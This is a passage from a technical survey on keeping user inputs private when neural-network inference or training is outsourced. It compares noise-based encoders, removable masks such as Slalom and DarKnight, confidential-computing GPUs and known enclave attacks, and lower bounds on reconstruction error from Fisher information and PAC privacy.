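Xia and colleagues report that their method increased reconstruction error by an average of 12.9% for CIFAR-10 and 40.1% for a collection of faces, with no loss of accuracy. The improvement is consistent but small. On CIFAR-10, the average SSIM of the reconstructions fell only from 0.667 to 0.637, and their typical error rose from about 31 to 33 brightness levels out of 255. Most of the protection came from the defences they added their method to.

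The theorem gives no usable guarantee for these systems because nobody can calculate the entropy of natural images. Xia and colleagues substitute a constant for that entropy, so their measure can rank two versions of a network but cannot quantify the minimum error.

The formula also gives no useful minimum error when data are low-rank. For the evenly spread data in the earlier example, it gives 0.5, which is exactly the attacker's true error. For the data confined to 30 directions, the attacker knows that the other 3,042 values are zero, so the conditional entropy is minus infinity and the guaranteed minimum error is zero, although the true error is about 1%. Fisher information provides another way to calculate a minimum error.

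### What an average can hide

The main objection to counting bits is that an average can hide a severe leak. Suppose a defence exposes the complete photograph of one user in a million and leaks nothing about the others. A CIFAR-10 image is 24,576 bits, so the average leak is only about 0.025 bits. That is less than the 0.03 bits allowed by Gaussian noise at ε = 1, but the limit for Gaussian noise holds for each photograph separately. A total can also hide the leak of a sensitive attribute. One bit is enough to reveal whether a patient has a particular disease, and we can't tell from a total of 100 bits whether that bit is among them.

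Xiao and Devadas offer a partial reply. Their theorem limits an attacker's success at any task, including guessing a single attribute. If the attacker would succeed with probability p₀ without seeing the output and with probability p after seeing it, then

p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I(X; Y), in nats

A leak of one nat raises an attacker's chance of picking the right input from 100 equally likely ones from 1% to at most 36%. A leak of 0.03 bits raises the chance of guessing an evenly split yes-or-no attribute from 50% to at most about 60%.

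This protects every attribute as long as the total is small. At 100 bits, an attacker could know any evenly split yes-or-no attribute with certainty without violating the inequality. The probability p is also an average over people, so it does not guarantee protection for one user in a million.

A stricter approach is to limit the information an attacker can gain about each part of the data, even if they already know all the rest. *Privacy-Utility Trade-off of Linear Regression under Random Projections and Additive Noise* (2019) does this for each entry in a data table, whatever the distribution of the data. For entries with a mean square of at most 1, a limit of b bits per entry requires a noise variance of 1/(2^(2b) − 1), so a limit of 0.1 bits requires σ ≈ 2.6. At that limit, an image with 3,072 entries could still leak around 300 bits in total.

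Setting the limit for a whole photograph, whatever the distribution of photographs, would close that gap and protect the unlucky user, but it would also bring back much of the noise that averaging had made unnecessary. This is because, for inputs from a finite set, conditional limits of this kind are equivalent to differential privacy, according to a proof cited by Xiang and colleagues.

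## Noise that the trusted side removes, and GPUs that can be trusted

The methods so far never remove the noise, so the server's classifier has to work with the same noisy values the attacker sees. If the trusted side could remove the noise after the GPU had finished, it could hide the input under very strong noise and still get an accurate prediction.

Linear operations make this possible. If f is a convolution or a matrix multiplication, then

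f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)

The enclave adds a random mask r to x, sends the sum to the GPU, and subtracts f(r) from the reply. Suppose f doubles its input, x is 3 and r is 1,000. The GPU receives 1,003 and returns 2,006, and the enclave subtracts 2,000 to get the right answer, 6.

ReLU is not linear, so the enclave has to remove the mask before each non-linear step, carry out that step itself, and mask the result again for the next layer.

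### Slalom: masks prepared in advance

The enclave also needs f(r), which takes as much work to compute as f(x). In Slalom, the enclave computes f(r) before the user's data arrive and stores it encrypted in ordinary memory. It uses each mask only once, because an operator who saw two inputs under the same mask could subtract one from the other.

Slalom uses uniformly random masks instead of Gaussian noise. Tramèr and Boneh multiply every value by 256, round it to a whole number, and do all the arithmetic modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3, so totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each mask is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2²⁴ − 4. If the range were only 0 to 9, an operator who saw a 2 could not tell whether it was 3 plus a mask of 9 or 7 plus a mask of 5, because both totals wrap around to 2. The operator therefore learns nothing about the input from the masked value, as long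 as they cannot predict the output of the mask generator.

The only loss of accuracy comes from rounding to whole numbers. On ImageNet, rounding lowered VGG16 from 71.0% to 70.6%, MobileNet from 70.7% to 70.5% and ResNet-50 from 76.9% to 76.4%. The enclave can also run a quick random check on each of the GPU's answers, which matters if the operator is malicious rather than curious.

Slalom's reported speed excludes the time spent preparing masks. Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues (2024), in *Slalom at the Carnival*, point out that preparing and using the masks takes longer in total than running the whole network in the enclave. Slalom therefore helps only if the enclave has idle time between requests, and a burst of requests can use up its stock of masks. The researchers also found that Slalom's prototype computed the masks' effects outside the enclave, which is described as insecure in a comment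 in the code.

Their remedy, Carnival, has the GPU do most of the preparation. The GPU applies the network's weights to a public list of random vectors. The enclave secretly picks some of those vectors and adds them up to make a mask, then adds up the matching results to get the output of the weights on that mask. To recover the mask, an operator would have to work out which vectors the enclave picked, a version of the subset sum problem, which cryptographers believe to be hard. Bruhns and colleagues estimate that this makes the preparation 2.2 to 11 times faster. Like Slalom, Carnival is designed only for inference.

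### DarKnight: mixing inputs with noise

DarKnight supports training because its GPUs also compute the effect of the noise. The enclave mixes K inputs and one random noise array r in K + 1 different proportions, and sends each mixture to a different GPU. After the GPUs apply the layer's weights, the enclave solves K + 1 equations in K + 1 unknowns to recover the K outputs.

Take two inputs of one pixel each, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5, with noise r = 1,000 and a layer that doubles its input.

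| GPU | Mixture | Value received | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ + x₂ + r | 1,008 | 2,016 |
| 2 | x₁ − x₂ + r | 998 | 1,996 |
| 3 | x₁ + x₂ − r | −992 | −1,984 |

Half the difference between the first two replies is 10, the correct output for x₂, and half the sum of the last two is 6, the correct output for x₁. The real system draws new proportions at random for each group of inputs and keeps them secret in the enclave. The method needs one extra computation for every K inputs.

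Training also requires the gradient for the layer's weights, which is δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the gradients of the error with respect to the two outputs. With δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 2, this gradient is 3 + 10 = 13. The GPUs already hold the mixtures, so the first GPU multiplies its mixture by δ₂, the second by δ₁ − δ₂ and the third by δ₁. They return 2,016, −998 and −992. The noise cancels when these are added, leaving 26, which the enclave halves to get 13. This works because training requires only the sum over the batch, not the separate products.

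The GPUs receive δ₁ and δ₂ without a mask. *DarKnight* justifies this on the grounds that computing these gradients does not involve the layer's inputs. However, as in AsymML, the zeros in these gradients can show where each filter responded to the image. The mask does not hide this pattern, and the system's privacy theorem does not cover it.

### Rounding brings back a trade-off

In exact arithmetic, the strength of the noise would not affect accuracy. But GPUs usually store numbers with a limited number of digits, and strong noise leaves fewer of them for the activation. The single-precision format keeps about seven digits. It stores 0.3 almost perfectly, but the nearest it can get to 20,000.3 is about 20,000.3008, so subtracting 20,000 gives 0.3008. The GPU makes more rounding errors each time it adds a product to a running total.

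Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram (2021), in *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware*, measured the effect on ImageNet with a version of DarKnight that uses Gaussian noise. They scaled the inputs to absolute values of at most 1, so the noise variance is roughly the ratio of noise to signal. The table also includes a stronger noise level from the first version of *DarKnight*, with the leak calculated as for the other rows.

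| Noise variance | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | MobileNet | Maximum leak per value (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 64.26% | 72.93% | 64.96% | – |
| 1.6 × 10⁷ | 64.23% | 72.46% | 64.99% | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2.5 × 10⁷ | 64.25% | 72.35% | 64.81% | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁸ | 64.25% | 71.87% | 64.54% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 × 10⁸ | 64.24% | 72.24% | 64.87% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 9 × 10⁸ | 64.22% | 70.78% | 64.41% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

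With noise variances seven orders of magnitude above the signal's, ResNet-152 lost at most 0.6 points and the other two networks at most 0.15, which Hashemi and colleagues consider negligible. At eight orders of magnitude, ResNet-152 lost about one point. It is by far the deepest of the three, so rounding errors can build up over more layers. But the loss does not grow steadily with the variance, so chance probably affects it too, and so may the mean of the noise, which was 10,000 in some tests and zero in others.

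In training on CIFAR-100, noise with a variance of 10⁸ lowered VGG16's accuracy by less than 0.001 after 50 passes through the data.

These losses are tiny for such strong noise. By the classical formula, noise with a variance of 4 × 10⁸ gives an encoded photograph a privacy budget of about ε = 0.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, even when any two photographs count as neighbouring inputs. At that budget, a classifier that had only the noisy photograph could be at most 0.2% accurate on ImageNet. This limit does not apply to ResNet-152, which scored 72%, because the enclave removes the noise.

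The leak is harder to judge than the last column suggests. Hashemi and colleagues claim "perfect privacy" when the bound for a single value is smaller than the rounding error of the number format. But VGG16's linear layers send the GPUs 9.1 million values per image, by Tramèr and Boneh's count, so the leak could total 0.7 bits per image at a noise variance of 4 × 10⁸ and 16 bits at 1.6 × 10⁷. Training adds to the leak because each pass uses new noise, and after 100 passes the 0.7 bits become 66. These totals assume that activations in every layer stay between −1 and 1, as the inputs do.

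The final version of *DarKnight*, presented at a conference in 2021, abandoned Gaussian noise. Like Slalom, it rounds values to whole numbers and uses masks that wrap around, though its modulus is 2²⁵ − 39. As a result, no single GPU can extract any information from its mixtures. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 passes was within 0.01 of ordinary training for all three networks tested. When the trusted side can remove the mask, Gaussian noise has little advantage except that the network can keep its usual number format.

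### What if the GPUs share their data?

DarKnight's protection depends on the GPUs not pooling the values they receive. In the example, anyone who has the values sent to the first two GPUs can subtract 998 from 1,008, which cancels the noise regardless of its strength, and halve the result to get x₂.

The first version of the paper stated its limit on leakage for an attacker who sees every mixture, and treated the mixing proportions as fixed. That limit cannot be right, because such an attacker has the same equations as the enclave and can solve them exactly. Hashemi and colleagues corrected this in 2021 by giving each GPU only one mixture.

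They also extended the system to tolerate some collusion by using more noise arrays. With K inputs in each group, up to M colluding GPUs and one GPU to check the results, the number of GPUs K′ must satisfy

K + M + 1 ≤ K′

Protecting two images against two colluding GPUs therefore takes five GPUs. If all of them collude, there is no guarantee.

The conference version explicitly addresses a cloud in which attackers have compromised some machines, not a wholly untrusted provider. This adversary is much weaker than the one assumed in most of this field, a data centre operator who can read every GPU. Hashemi and colleagues suggest renting GPUs in different regions or from different companies, but that would send every layer's activations over long-distance connections, which Tramèr and Boneh considered prohibitive. Slalom does not need to assume that some machines are uncompromised, because it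 uses each mask only once, to hide a single array.

### The price of removing the noise

Removable masks reduce speed instead of accuracy. DarKnight trained VGG16 on ImageNet about 8 times faster than the enclave alone, ResNet-50 4.2 times faster and MobileNetV2 2.2 times faster. Sending data while the processors were computing raised the average speed-up to 6.5 times. Three unprotected GPUs were still 24 to 41 times faster than DarKnight.

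Without that overlap, GPU computation took only 4% to 6% of the time. The enclave's non-linear operations took 50% to 75%, and communication took 20% to 26%. A faster GPU would therefore make almost no difference. ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 gain the least because they use batch normalisation, which is slow and has to stay in the enclave.

Permanent noise avoids much of this because, once a phone or an enclave has sent a noisy activation, the server can run all the remaining layers, including the non-linear ones, and send back only the final result. This is why Delta, which exposes one noisy residual per image, was faster than Slalom.

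### GPUs with their own protection

All of these designs assume that the GPU cannot be trusted. That was true of every GPU on the market when Slalom appeared, but Nvidia's H100 and its successors have a confidential computing mode that extends the processor's protected area to include the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud rents out such machines.

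Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how the newer B200 works with Intel's TDX, which encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine. The system also encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after the remote attestation checks succeed. The user's data, the intermediate activations and the model's weights should remain hidden from the operator without adding noise or changing the network.

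The cost in speed is small.

| Hardware and task | Measured by | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| H100, language model inference | Chrapek and Copik | 4–8% |
| B200, inference, well configured | Asad and Grunseid | about 1–3% |
| B200, inference, poorly configured | Asad and Grunseid | 30–40% |
| Eight B200s, training | Asad and Grunseid | 10–13% |

In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and Copik found that the performance loss shrank as batches and inputs grew, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200. The GPU computes as fast as before, and the delay comes from communication. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, each instruction from the processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. A simulated language model that sent about 181 instructions per step ran 2.4 times slower, but bundling them into one reduced the slowdown to 4%. Training slows down more because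 the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and measured only speed, assuming that the system was secure. Still, the slowdowns they found are similar to those found by Chrapek and Copik at ETH Zurich, and both are far smaller than those of the earlier designs. A user who would accept DarKnight's security already has to trust an Intel enclave. Trusting Nvidia as well removes the need to divide the network, and so avoids the loss of accuracy that dividing it causes.

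### Known limits of enclaves

That trust has weakened somewhat since 2025. TEE.fail, an attack by researchers at Purdue and Georgia Tech, affects GPUs as well as CPUs. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost less than $1,000, and the extracted keys could let an attacker run AI workloads without any of the promised protection. The attestation check would still succeed, so the user would have no warning. Researchers had announced two other physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, weeks earlier.

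*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) disclosed another attack. It can interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD hardware, and on Intel TDX it also lets an attacker forge the evidence that a virtual machine is trustworthy.

SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying that physical attacks are outside their threat model. This position is reasonable if the attacker is another customer or a remote hacker, but less reassuring if the attacker is the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machines.

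Some weaknesses can be exploited without physical access. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, showed that the software managing a cloud machine could recover the prompts that users sent to a language model protected by TDX. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a weakness in how users connect to enclaves that could lead them to verify a genuine server and then send their data to a compromised one.

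These attacks are not a reason to return to masks or AsymML, because those systems rely on enclaves too. An operator who breaks into Slalom's or DarKnight's enclave can read the unmasked activations there. Only noise added on the user's own phone or computer withstands these attacks, because the data centre never receives a clean copy. This noise reduces accuracy, but users don't have to trust any hardware except their own.

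## Bounding how well any attacker can reconstruct the input

Some researchers try to prove a lower bound on reconstruction error, a mean squared error that no attacker can beat on average. They do so because privacy budgets and mutual information don't measure how closely an attacker could copy a user's photograph. A privacy budget limits how sure the attacker can be, and mutual information counts bits. A bound on reconstruction error is a weaker guarantee than differential privacy, because the attacker may still be able to tell a cat from a lorry. Supporters accept this weakness because a privacy budget strict enough to hide that difference leaves the activation useless for classification.

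### Fisher information

The layers on the trusted side, together with any noise they add, form an encoder. Its sensitivities make up a matrix J, with a row for each entry of the activation and a column for each input value. Each number in J is the rate at which one activation entry changes as one input value changes. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the Fisher information matrix is

JᵀJ / σ²

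Suppose the input has two pixels, and the encoder multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 0.1, then adds noise with σ = 1. The Fisher information is 100 for the first pixel and 0.01 for the second. An attacker who undoes the multiplication estimates the first pixel with error variance 0.01 and the second with error variance 100. In both cases the error variance is one divided by the Fisher information.

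Doubling σ divides the Fisher information by four in every direction. The information also depends on the encoder through JᵀJ, which can be large in some directions and small or zero in others. In a real network these directions are mixtures of pixels, and the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix give the information along each.

The calculation needs derivatives, which ReLU and max pooling lack at some points. Researchers therefore replace these operations with smooth alternatives, such as GELU and average pooling.

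### Setting the noise from a target

Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, applied this idea to split inference. They summarised the matrix in one number, the diagonal Fisher information leakage (dFIL):

dFIL = Tr(JᵀJ) / (d·σ²)

Here d is the number of input values and Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. An attacker is unbiased if their reconstructions would average to the true input over many draws of the noise. By the Cramér–Rao bound from statistics, an unbiased attacker's mean squared error is at least 1/dFIL.

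To reach a chosen dFIL, the device sets

σ = √(Tr(JᵀJ) / (d·dFIL))

In the two-pixel example, a target of 1/dFIL = 1 requires σ ≈ 7.1. The required σ varies with the input because J does. If the device adjusts σ for each photograph, the strength of the noise itself reveals something about the photograph, and the formula does not account for this leak.

Real attackers are usually biased, because they use what they know about pictures. An attacker who ignores the activation and always guesses the average picture has an error equal to the variance of the pictures, however strong the noise. Maeng and colleagues scaled their CIFAR-10 images to a variance of about 1, so this attacker's error is about 1 even when 1/dFIL is 10 or 100. Values that high can rank noise levels, but they are not lower bounds on a real attacker's error. When Maeng and colleagues tested a white-box attack that favours smooth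 images, its reconstructions showed nothing recognisable once 1/dFIL reached 10.

Two measures help recover the accuracy lost to noise. A compression layer reduces the number of channels before the device adds noise, and a matching layer on the server restores the original number. A training penalty on Tr(JᵀJ)/‖a‖², where a is the activation, reduces the noise needed relative to the signal. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which was 93.08% without noise.

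| Position of the cut | 1/dFIL | Noise alone | With compression | With compression and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 1 | 10.26% | 10.65% | 24.27% |
| After the first convolution | 10 | 9.86% | 10.49% | 13.57% |
| After block 4 | 1 | 58.84% | 91.42% | 91.95% |
| After block 4 | 10 | 17.75% | 85.00% | 86.93% |
| After block 4 | 100 | 11.54% | 40.45% | 47.73% |
| After block 6 | 10 | 91.33% | 92.57% | 90.24% |
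| After block 6 | 100 | 70.88% | 87.40% | 84.50% |

With the cut after the first convolution, the network did little better than guessing. Later cuts gave much higher accuracy but required more computation on the device. Compression made the largest difference when the cut was after block 4, raising accuracy from 17.75% to 85.00% at 1/dFIL = 10.

### Allowing for what the attacker knows

Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, extended the bound to any attacker, biased or not. They used the van Trees inequality, which adds the attacker's prior knowledge to the information in the activation. If π(x) is the probability density of the inputs, the prior information is the matrix

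S = E[∇log π(x) · ∇log π(x)ᵀ]

where E is the average over inputs. For Gaussian data, S is one divided by the variance in each direction. It is large where the data hardly vary, since an attacker can guess well there. The bound is

average MSE ≥ d / (Tr(E[JᵀJ])/σ² + Tr(S))

If the activation carries no information about the input and the data are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, the lower bound on reconstruction error equals that variance, which is the error from always guessing the average image. The bound must apply to error averaged over inputs, because an attack that always outputs one particular photograph reconstructs that photograph perfectly without using the activation, though it fails on others.

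In a test on Gaussian data, an attacker who used the prior achieved a lower reconstruction error than the Cramér–Rao bound, but not lower than the new bound. A network trained to reconstruct images gave the same result on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classifier became more accurate, partly because Maeng and colleagues now trained it with noise. At 1/dFIL = 10, its accuracy was 74.44% when the network was split after the first convolution and 91.35% when it was split after block 4, compared with 92.70% without noise.

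They also compared this way of setting the noise with differential privacy, setting both noise levels to guarantee the same floor on reconstruction error against unbiased attackers. At a floor of 0.01, a typical error of about 25 brightness levels out of 255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.52% with Fisher information and 33% with differential privacy. The comparison favours Fisher information because it measures only reconstruction error, while the differentially private encoder also limits how well an attacker can tell any two photographs apart.

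### Treating each direction separately

The 2023 floor can be far too low. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, point out that it adds up the information over all directions before inverting the total, so a single very sensitive direction can outweigh many insensitive ones. Their bound inverts the matrix first and then takes the trace:

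average MSE ≥ (1/d) · Tr((E[JᵀJ]/σ² + S)⁻¹)

In the two-pixel example, let each pixel have a prior information of 1, as a Gaussian value with variance 1 would. The two bounds are then

2023: 2 / (100 + 0.01 + 2) = 0.02

2026: ½ · (1/101 + 1/1.01) = 0.50

The best possible attacker's average error is exactly 0.50. That attacker recovers the first pixel almost perfectly and learns hardly anything about the second. The two bounds agree only when the total information is equal in every direction. The example also shows that a lower bound on average error can seem safe even when one of the pixels is exposed.

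The 2026 bound also works better for low-rank data. In an earlier example, 3,072 values varied in only 30 directions and the best attacker's error was 1%, but the formula based on conditional entropy guaranteed nothing. The 2023 bound fails there too, because S, and therefore the whole sum, grows without limit as the variance in the unused directions shrinks to zero. In the 2026 bound, those directions contribute nothing, and the other 30 give the correct 1%.

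### Encoders that add no noise

Many proposed defences add no noise and rely on the network to discard enough of the input. The formulas above divide by σ², so they do not cover this case, and Hwang and colleagues prove a separate bound for it. Let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of unit length that span everything the encoder ignores for every input. Then

average MSE ≥ (1/d) · Tr((UᵀSU)⁻¹)

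For example, an encoder might send only the sum of two independent pixels, each with variance 1. The attacker then learns nothing about their difference. The floor on reconstruction error is 0.5, and the best attacker reaches it.

An encoder that ignores some directions has low rank, but low rank alone does not guarantee protection. The encoder has to ignore the same directions for every input, or the lower bound on reconstruction error falls to zero. The bound would therefore probably not help AsymML, because the principal channels that stay in its enclave differ from picture to picture. The data also have to vary in the ignored directions, so low-rank data make it easier to build a low-rank encoder that protects nothing. For example, if images vary in only 30 of 3,072 directions and the encoder sends exactly those 30 values, it discards the other 3,042 directions and still reveals the whole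 image.

Real networks are rarely completely insensitive to a direction, so Hwang and colleagues count a direction as discarded if its eigenvalue is less than 10⁻⁴ of the largest, which means the network is less than 1% as sensitive to it as to the strongest direction. When they raised the threshold to 10⁻², attackers' reconstruction error fell below the supposed floor. The floor held with a threshold of zero but was very loose.

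The threshold of 10⁻⁴ worked in the paper's tests, but the proof does not cover it. Without noise, an operator can amplify a response that is just under 1% of full strength, as with AsymML's faint residual.

### Perceptual error and the ratio to the ceiling

Mean squared error is a poor guide to what a viewer recognises, so Hwang and colleagues extended their bounds to measures of the form ‖Ψ(x̂) − Ψ(x)‖², where x̂ is the reconstruction. LPIPS has this form, with Ψ standing for the activations of a trained network. For an encoder without noise, the floor is

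n² / E[‖t‖²]

where n is the average squared sensitivity of Ψ to the directions the encoder discards. The vector t reflects how strongly the prior constrains those directions and how sharply Ψ curves along them. The floor is high when the encoder discards details that matter to LPIPS and that an attacker cannot guess.

The version for noisy encoders sorts the directions into two groups, kept and discarded. Within each group it adds before it divides, as the 2023 bound did, which helps explain why the lower bounds on LPIPS were loose. Hwang and colleagues suggest that more groups might tighten them. Even a tight lower bound on LPIPS would not establish how much a reconstruction gives away, because LPIPS correlates only weakly with people's judgements of this.

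An absolute error is also hard to interpret. On MNIST, an attacker who draws any white squiggle on a black background gets a fairly low error. Hwang and colleagues therefore propose the ratio to ceiling (RTC):

RTC = ln(ceiling / floor)

The ceiling, Tr(S⁻¹)/d, is the value of the floor when the encoder reveals nothing. In the two-pixel example the ceiling is 1 and the floor is 0.50, so the RTC is 0.69. An RTC of zero means the activation did not lower the floor.

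In their examples, reconstructions at an RTC below 0.01 showed little of the original, but the safe value depends on the data. CIFAR-10 images were unrecognisable at 0.009, while some MNIST digits were still readable at 0.005. The average of all the sevens in MNIST looks like most individual sevens, so an attacker needs only the label to produce a readable reconstruction, and a useful activation has to contain the label. Hwang and colleagues conclude that no encoder can prevent this much reconstruction on MNIST while keeping high accuracy, and that a paper claiming otherwise probably used a weak attack.

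### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Hwang and colleagues used three attacks to test encoders with no noise and with very weak noise (σ = 0.001). Some encoders were linear, with random weights and a controlled number of outputs. Others were the first layers of image classifiers, cut at an early, middle or late layer.

- For Gaussian data and linear encoders, they could calculate the best possible reconstruction exactly.
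- For images, one attack searched for a picture that matched the activation and also looked realistic to a diffusion model, a type of image generator.
- Another attack trained a network to turn activations back into images.

The best attacker's error exactly matched the lower bound on reconstruction error for Gaussian data, and no attack on images achieved an error below the bound in the main tests. For linear encoders, the bound was reasonably tight in most cases, and it rose sharply once the encoder had fewer outputs than the image had values. The 2023 bound was tight only for noisy encoders with many more outputs than inputs.

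For trained encoders cut in the middle or late, attackers reconstructed inputs much less accurately than the bound allows. Hwang and colleagues suggest that either the bound misses some of the difficulty that depth adds or their attacks were too weak. There is some reason to suspect the attacks, because the trained network was the stronger attacker in the harder linear cases, but the researchers did not train one for each deep encoder because it took too long. Each result for MNIST and CIFAR-10 is also an average over only 16 images.

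The LPIPS lower bounds also held, but they were nearly flat when the encoder had fewer outputs than inputs, so they were little help in distinguishing a good encoder from a bad one.

### Whether the noise or the encoder protects

An encoder that discards a direction completely protects it even without noise, but a direction that is only weakened needs noise to protect it. In the two-pixel example, almost all of the floor of 0.50 comes from the second pixel, which the encoder shrinks to a tenth. With σ = 0.001 instead of 1, the floor drops to 0.00005, because the attacker can read even the shrunken value.

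The 2022 results are consistent with this. When Maeng and colleagues cut ResNet-18 after block 6, the attack failed at every noise level they tried, so the layers were already protecting the input against that attack. The noise had to provide all the protection when the cut came after the first convolution, and it ruined the classifier's accuracy.

Liu and colleagues studied how encoders protect images without added noise and found that the protection can appear suddenly, at a transition they call the Golden Partition Zone. In a 152-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the attacker's mean squared error stayed below 0.02, their threshold for a faithful copy, up to block 48. It rose sharply at block 49, where the feature maps shrink to 4×4 and images of the same class start to form tight clusters. Shrinking feature maps cannot be the whole explanation, because in VGG19 the error roughly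 doubled, from 0.066 to 0.137, between two layers with activations of the same size.

Liu and colleagues then strengthened the attack, which reduced the error by about a third at block 40, before the transition, but by only 14% at block 50, after it. This suggests that much of the detail is gone by block 50, but it doesn't establish a lower bound on the error, and a better attack might still recover what remains.

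This protection increases computation on the user's device instead of reducing accuracy. VGG19 reached the transition with 2.5% of its parameters on the device, but residual networks needed more than 78%, which removes much of the benefit of outsourcing. The vision transformer, which has a separate vector for every patch, never reached the transition.

The evidence for ImageNet is discouraging. Chaudhuri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds*, added Gaussian noise to the last activation before the classifier. Their method looks for a change v to the picture that hardly affects the activation. If v moves the activation by a distance z, an unbiased attacker's error variance for input value k is at least

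v_k² / (exp(z²/σ²) − 1)

This formula needs no derivatives, so it also covers networks with ReLU.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 97.9% | 95.1% | significant, but rounding pixels to black or white removes most of the error |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 70% | 50% | borderline |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 57% | 54% | none of practical use |
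| ImageNet, Swin-T | 64% | 54% | none of practical use |

On ImageNet, the lower bound on reconstruction error was too low to rule out reconstructions indistinguishable from the originals. This does not prove that such an attack exists, but it leaves the user with no guarantee against one. In all four networks, the activation had at least as many entries as the image had values, so the encoder could pass on the image without losing information. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend combining noise with shorter activations, which is consistent with the benefit of the compression layer on CIFAR-10.

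### Smoothed images, estimated priors and averages

The lower bounds on reconstruction error for real images rest on approximations. The proofs require a smooth probability density, which collections of photographs do not have, so researchers first add Gaussian noise to each image. The bound then applies to the noisy image. Hwang and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who recovered the original photograph perfectly would have a mean squared error of 0.01 against the noisy version, so a lower bound of 0.01 or less does not rule out perfect recovery of the photograph.

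The 2023 tests used smoothing with a standard deviation of 0.25, which gives an error of 0.0625, about the same as guessing a plain grey square for an average CIFAR-10 picture. When Maeng and colleagues reduced the smoothing to 0.01, an attack achieved a lower error than the calculated minimum. They suspect that their estimate of the prior failed because images lie close to a low-dimensional surface, where the probability changes abruptly.

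Smoothing also affects the ratio to ceiling (RTC). Most of the 3,072 directions of a small photograph contain little besides the added noise, but they all count towards the ceiling. An encoder that exposed only the few directions with the main content might therefore have a reassuringly low RTC. The published example pictures come from random linear encoders, which do not favour those directions.

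The true prior information S is unknown. Hwang and colleagues estimated it with a public diffusion model, which gave better results than the network used in 2023. They checked both estimates against a mathematical limit that the true S must satisfy. Both violated it in places, but the newer one did so less often and by less. If the estimate of S is too small, the calculated floor on reconstruction error is too high. An attacker may also know more than the general distribution of images, for instance from other photographs of the same person.

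Like mutual information, the floor is an average over images, so some photographs may leak far more than the average. It also averages over pixels, and in a portrait the background could account for most of the error while the face stays clear. Maeng and colleagues suggest calculating dFIL for each input so that the device can identify those that would leak too much before sending them.

### PAC privacy

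PAC privacy, which Xiao and Devadas introduced in 2022, is a more general way to limit reconstruction. It takes its name from "probably approximately correct" learning theory. The user defines a successful attack, such as a reconstruction within a certain distance of the original or a correct guess of one attribute. A mechanism is PAC private if no attacker who knows the mechanism and the data distribution can succeed with probability 1 − δ or more.

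The proof uses the inequality given earlier, which turns a limit on mutual information into a maximum success rate for any attacker. The proof treats the encoder as a black box, so it needs no derivatives or smoothed images. But the inequality requires knowing the success rate of blind guessing, which is hard to calculate for photographs.

Recent work has made the framework more practical, mostly for databases and trained models.

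- *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) proves that the leaks from successive queries at most add up, even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing earlier answers. The proof requires fresh calibration of the noise to what the attacker could have learned so far.
- *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) applies the method to database queries. It runs each query on many random subsets of the data and sets the noise variance to s²/(2B), where s² is the variance of the answers and B is the permitted leak in nats.
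- *PACZero* (2026) fine-tunes language models by releasing single bits, for which the exact leak is easy to calculate and can replace the Gaussian bound.
- *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) extends the approach to text that a model generates one token at a time.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that PAC privacy can give more general bounds than theirs, but object that nobody has tested those bounds against realistic attacks on encoders.

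Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, connect the two approaches by converting an upper bound on mutual information into a lower bound on reconstruction error, measured in pixels or in LPIPS. Like Xia and colleagues, they combine the leaked information with the entropy of the data, but instead of using a constant for the entropy, they estimate a lower bound on it from a sample of images, at a stated confidence level. To make the estimate feasible, they rotate the image data and divide it into small blocks of k values.

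Their results concern noise on training gradients, but the step that converts leaked information into a minimum reconstruction error works with any valid upper bound on the leak, so it could in principle apply to a noisy activation. The leak would have to be small, because the error bound for each block must assume that the whole leak concerns that block. With k = 8, a leak of one bit lowers the guaranteed squared error by 16%, while a leak of 100 bits divides it by about 30 million. Larger blocks reduce this penalty, but their entropy is harder to estimate.

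## Why noise lowers accuracy, and how much training can recover

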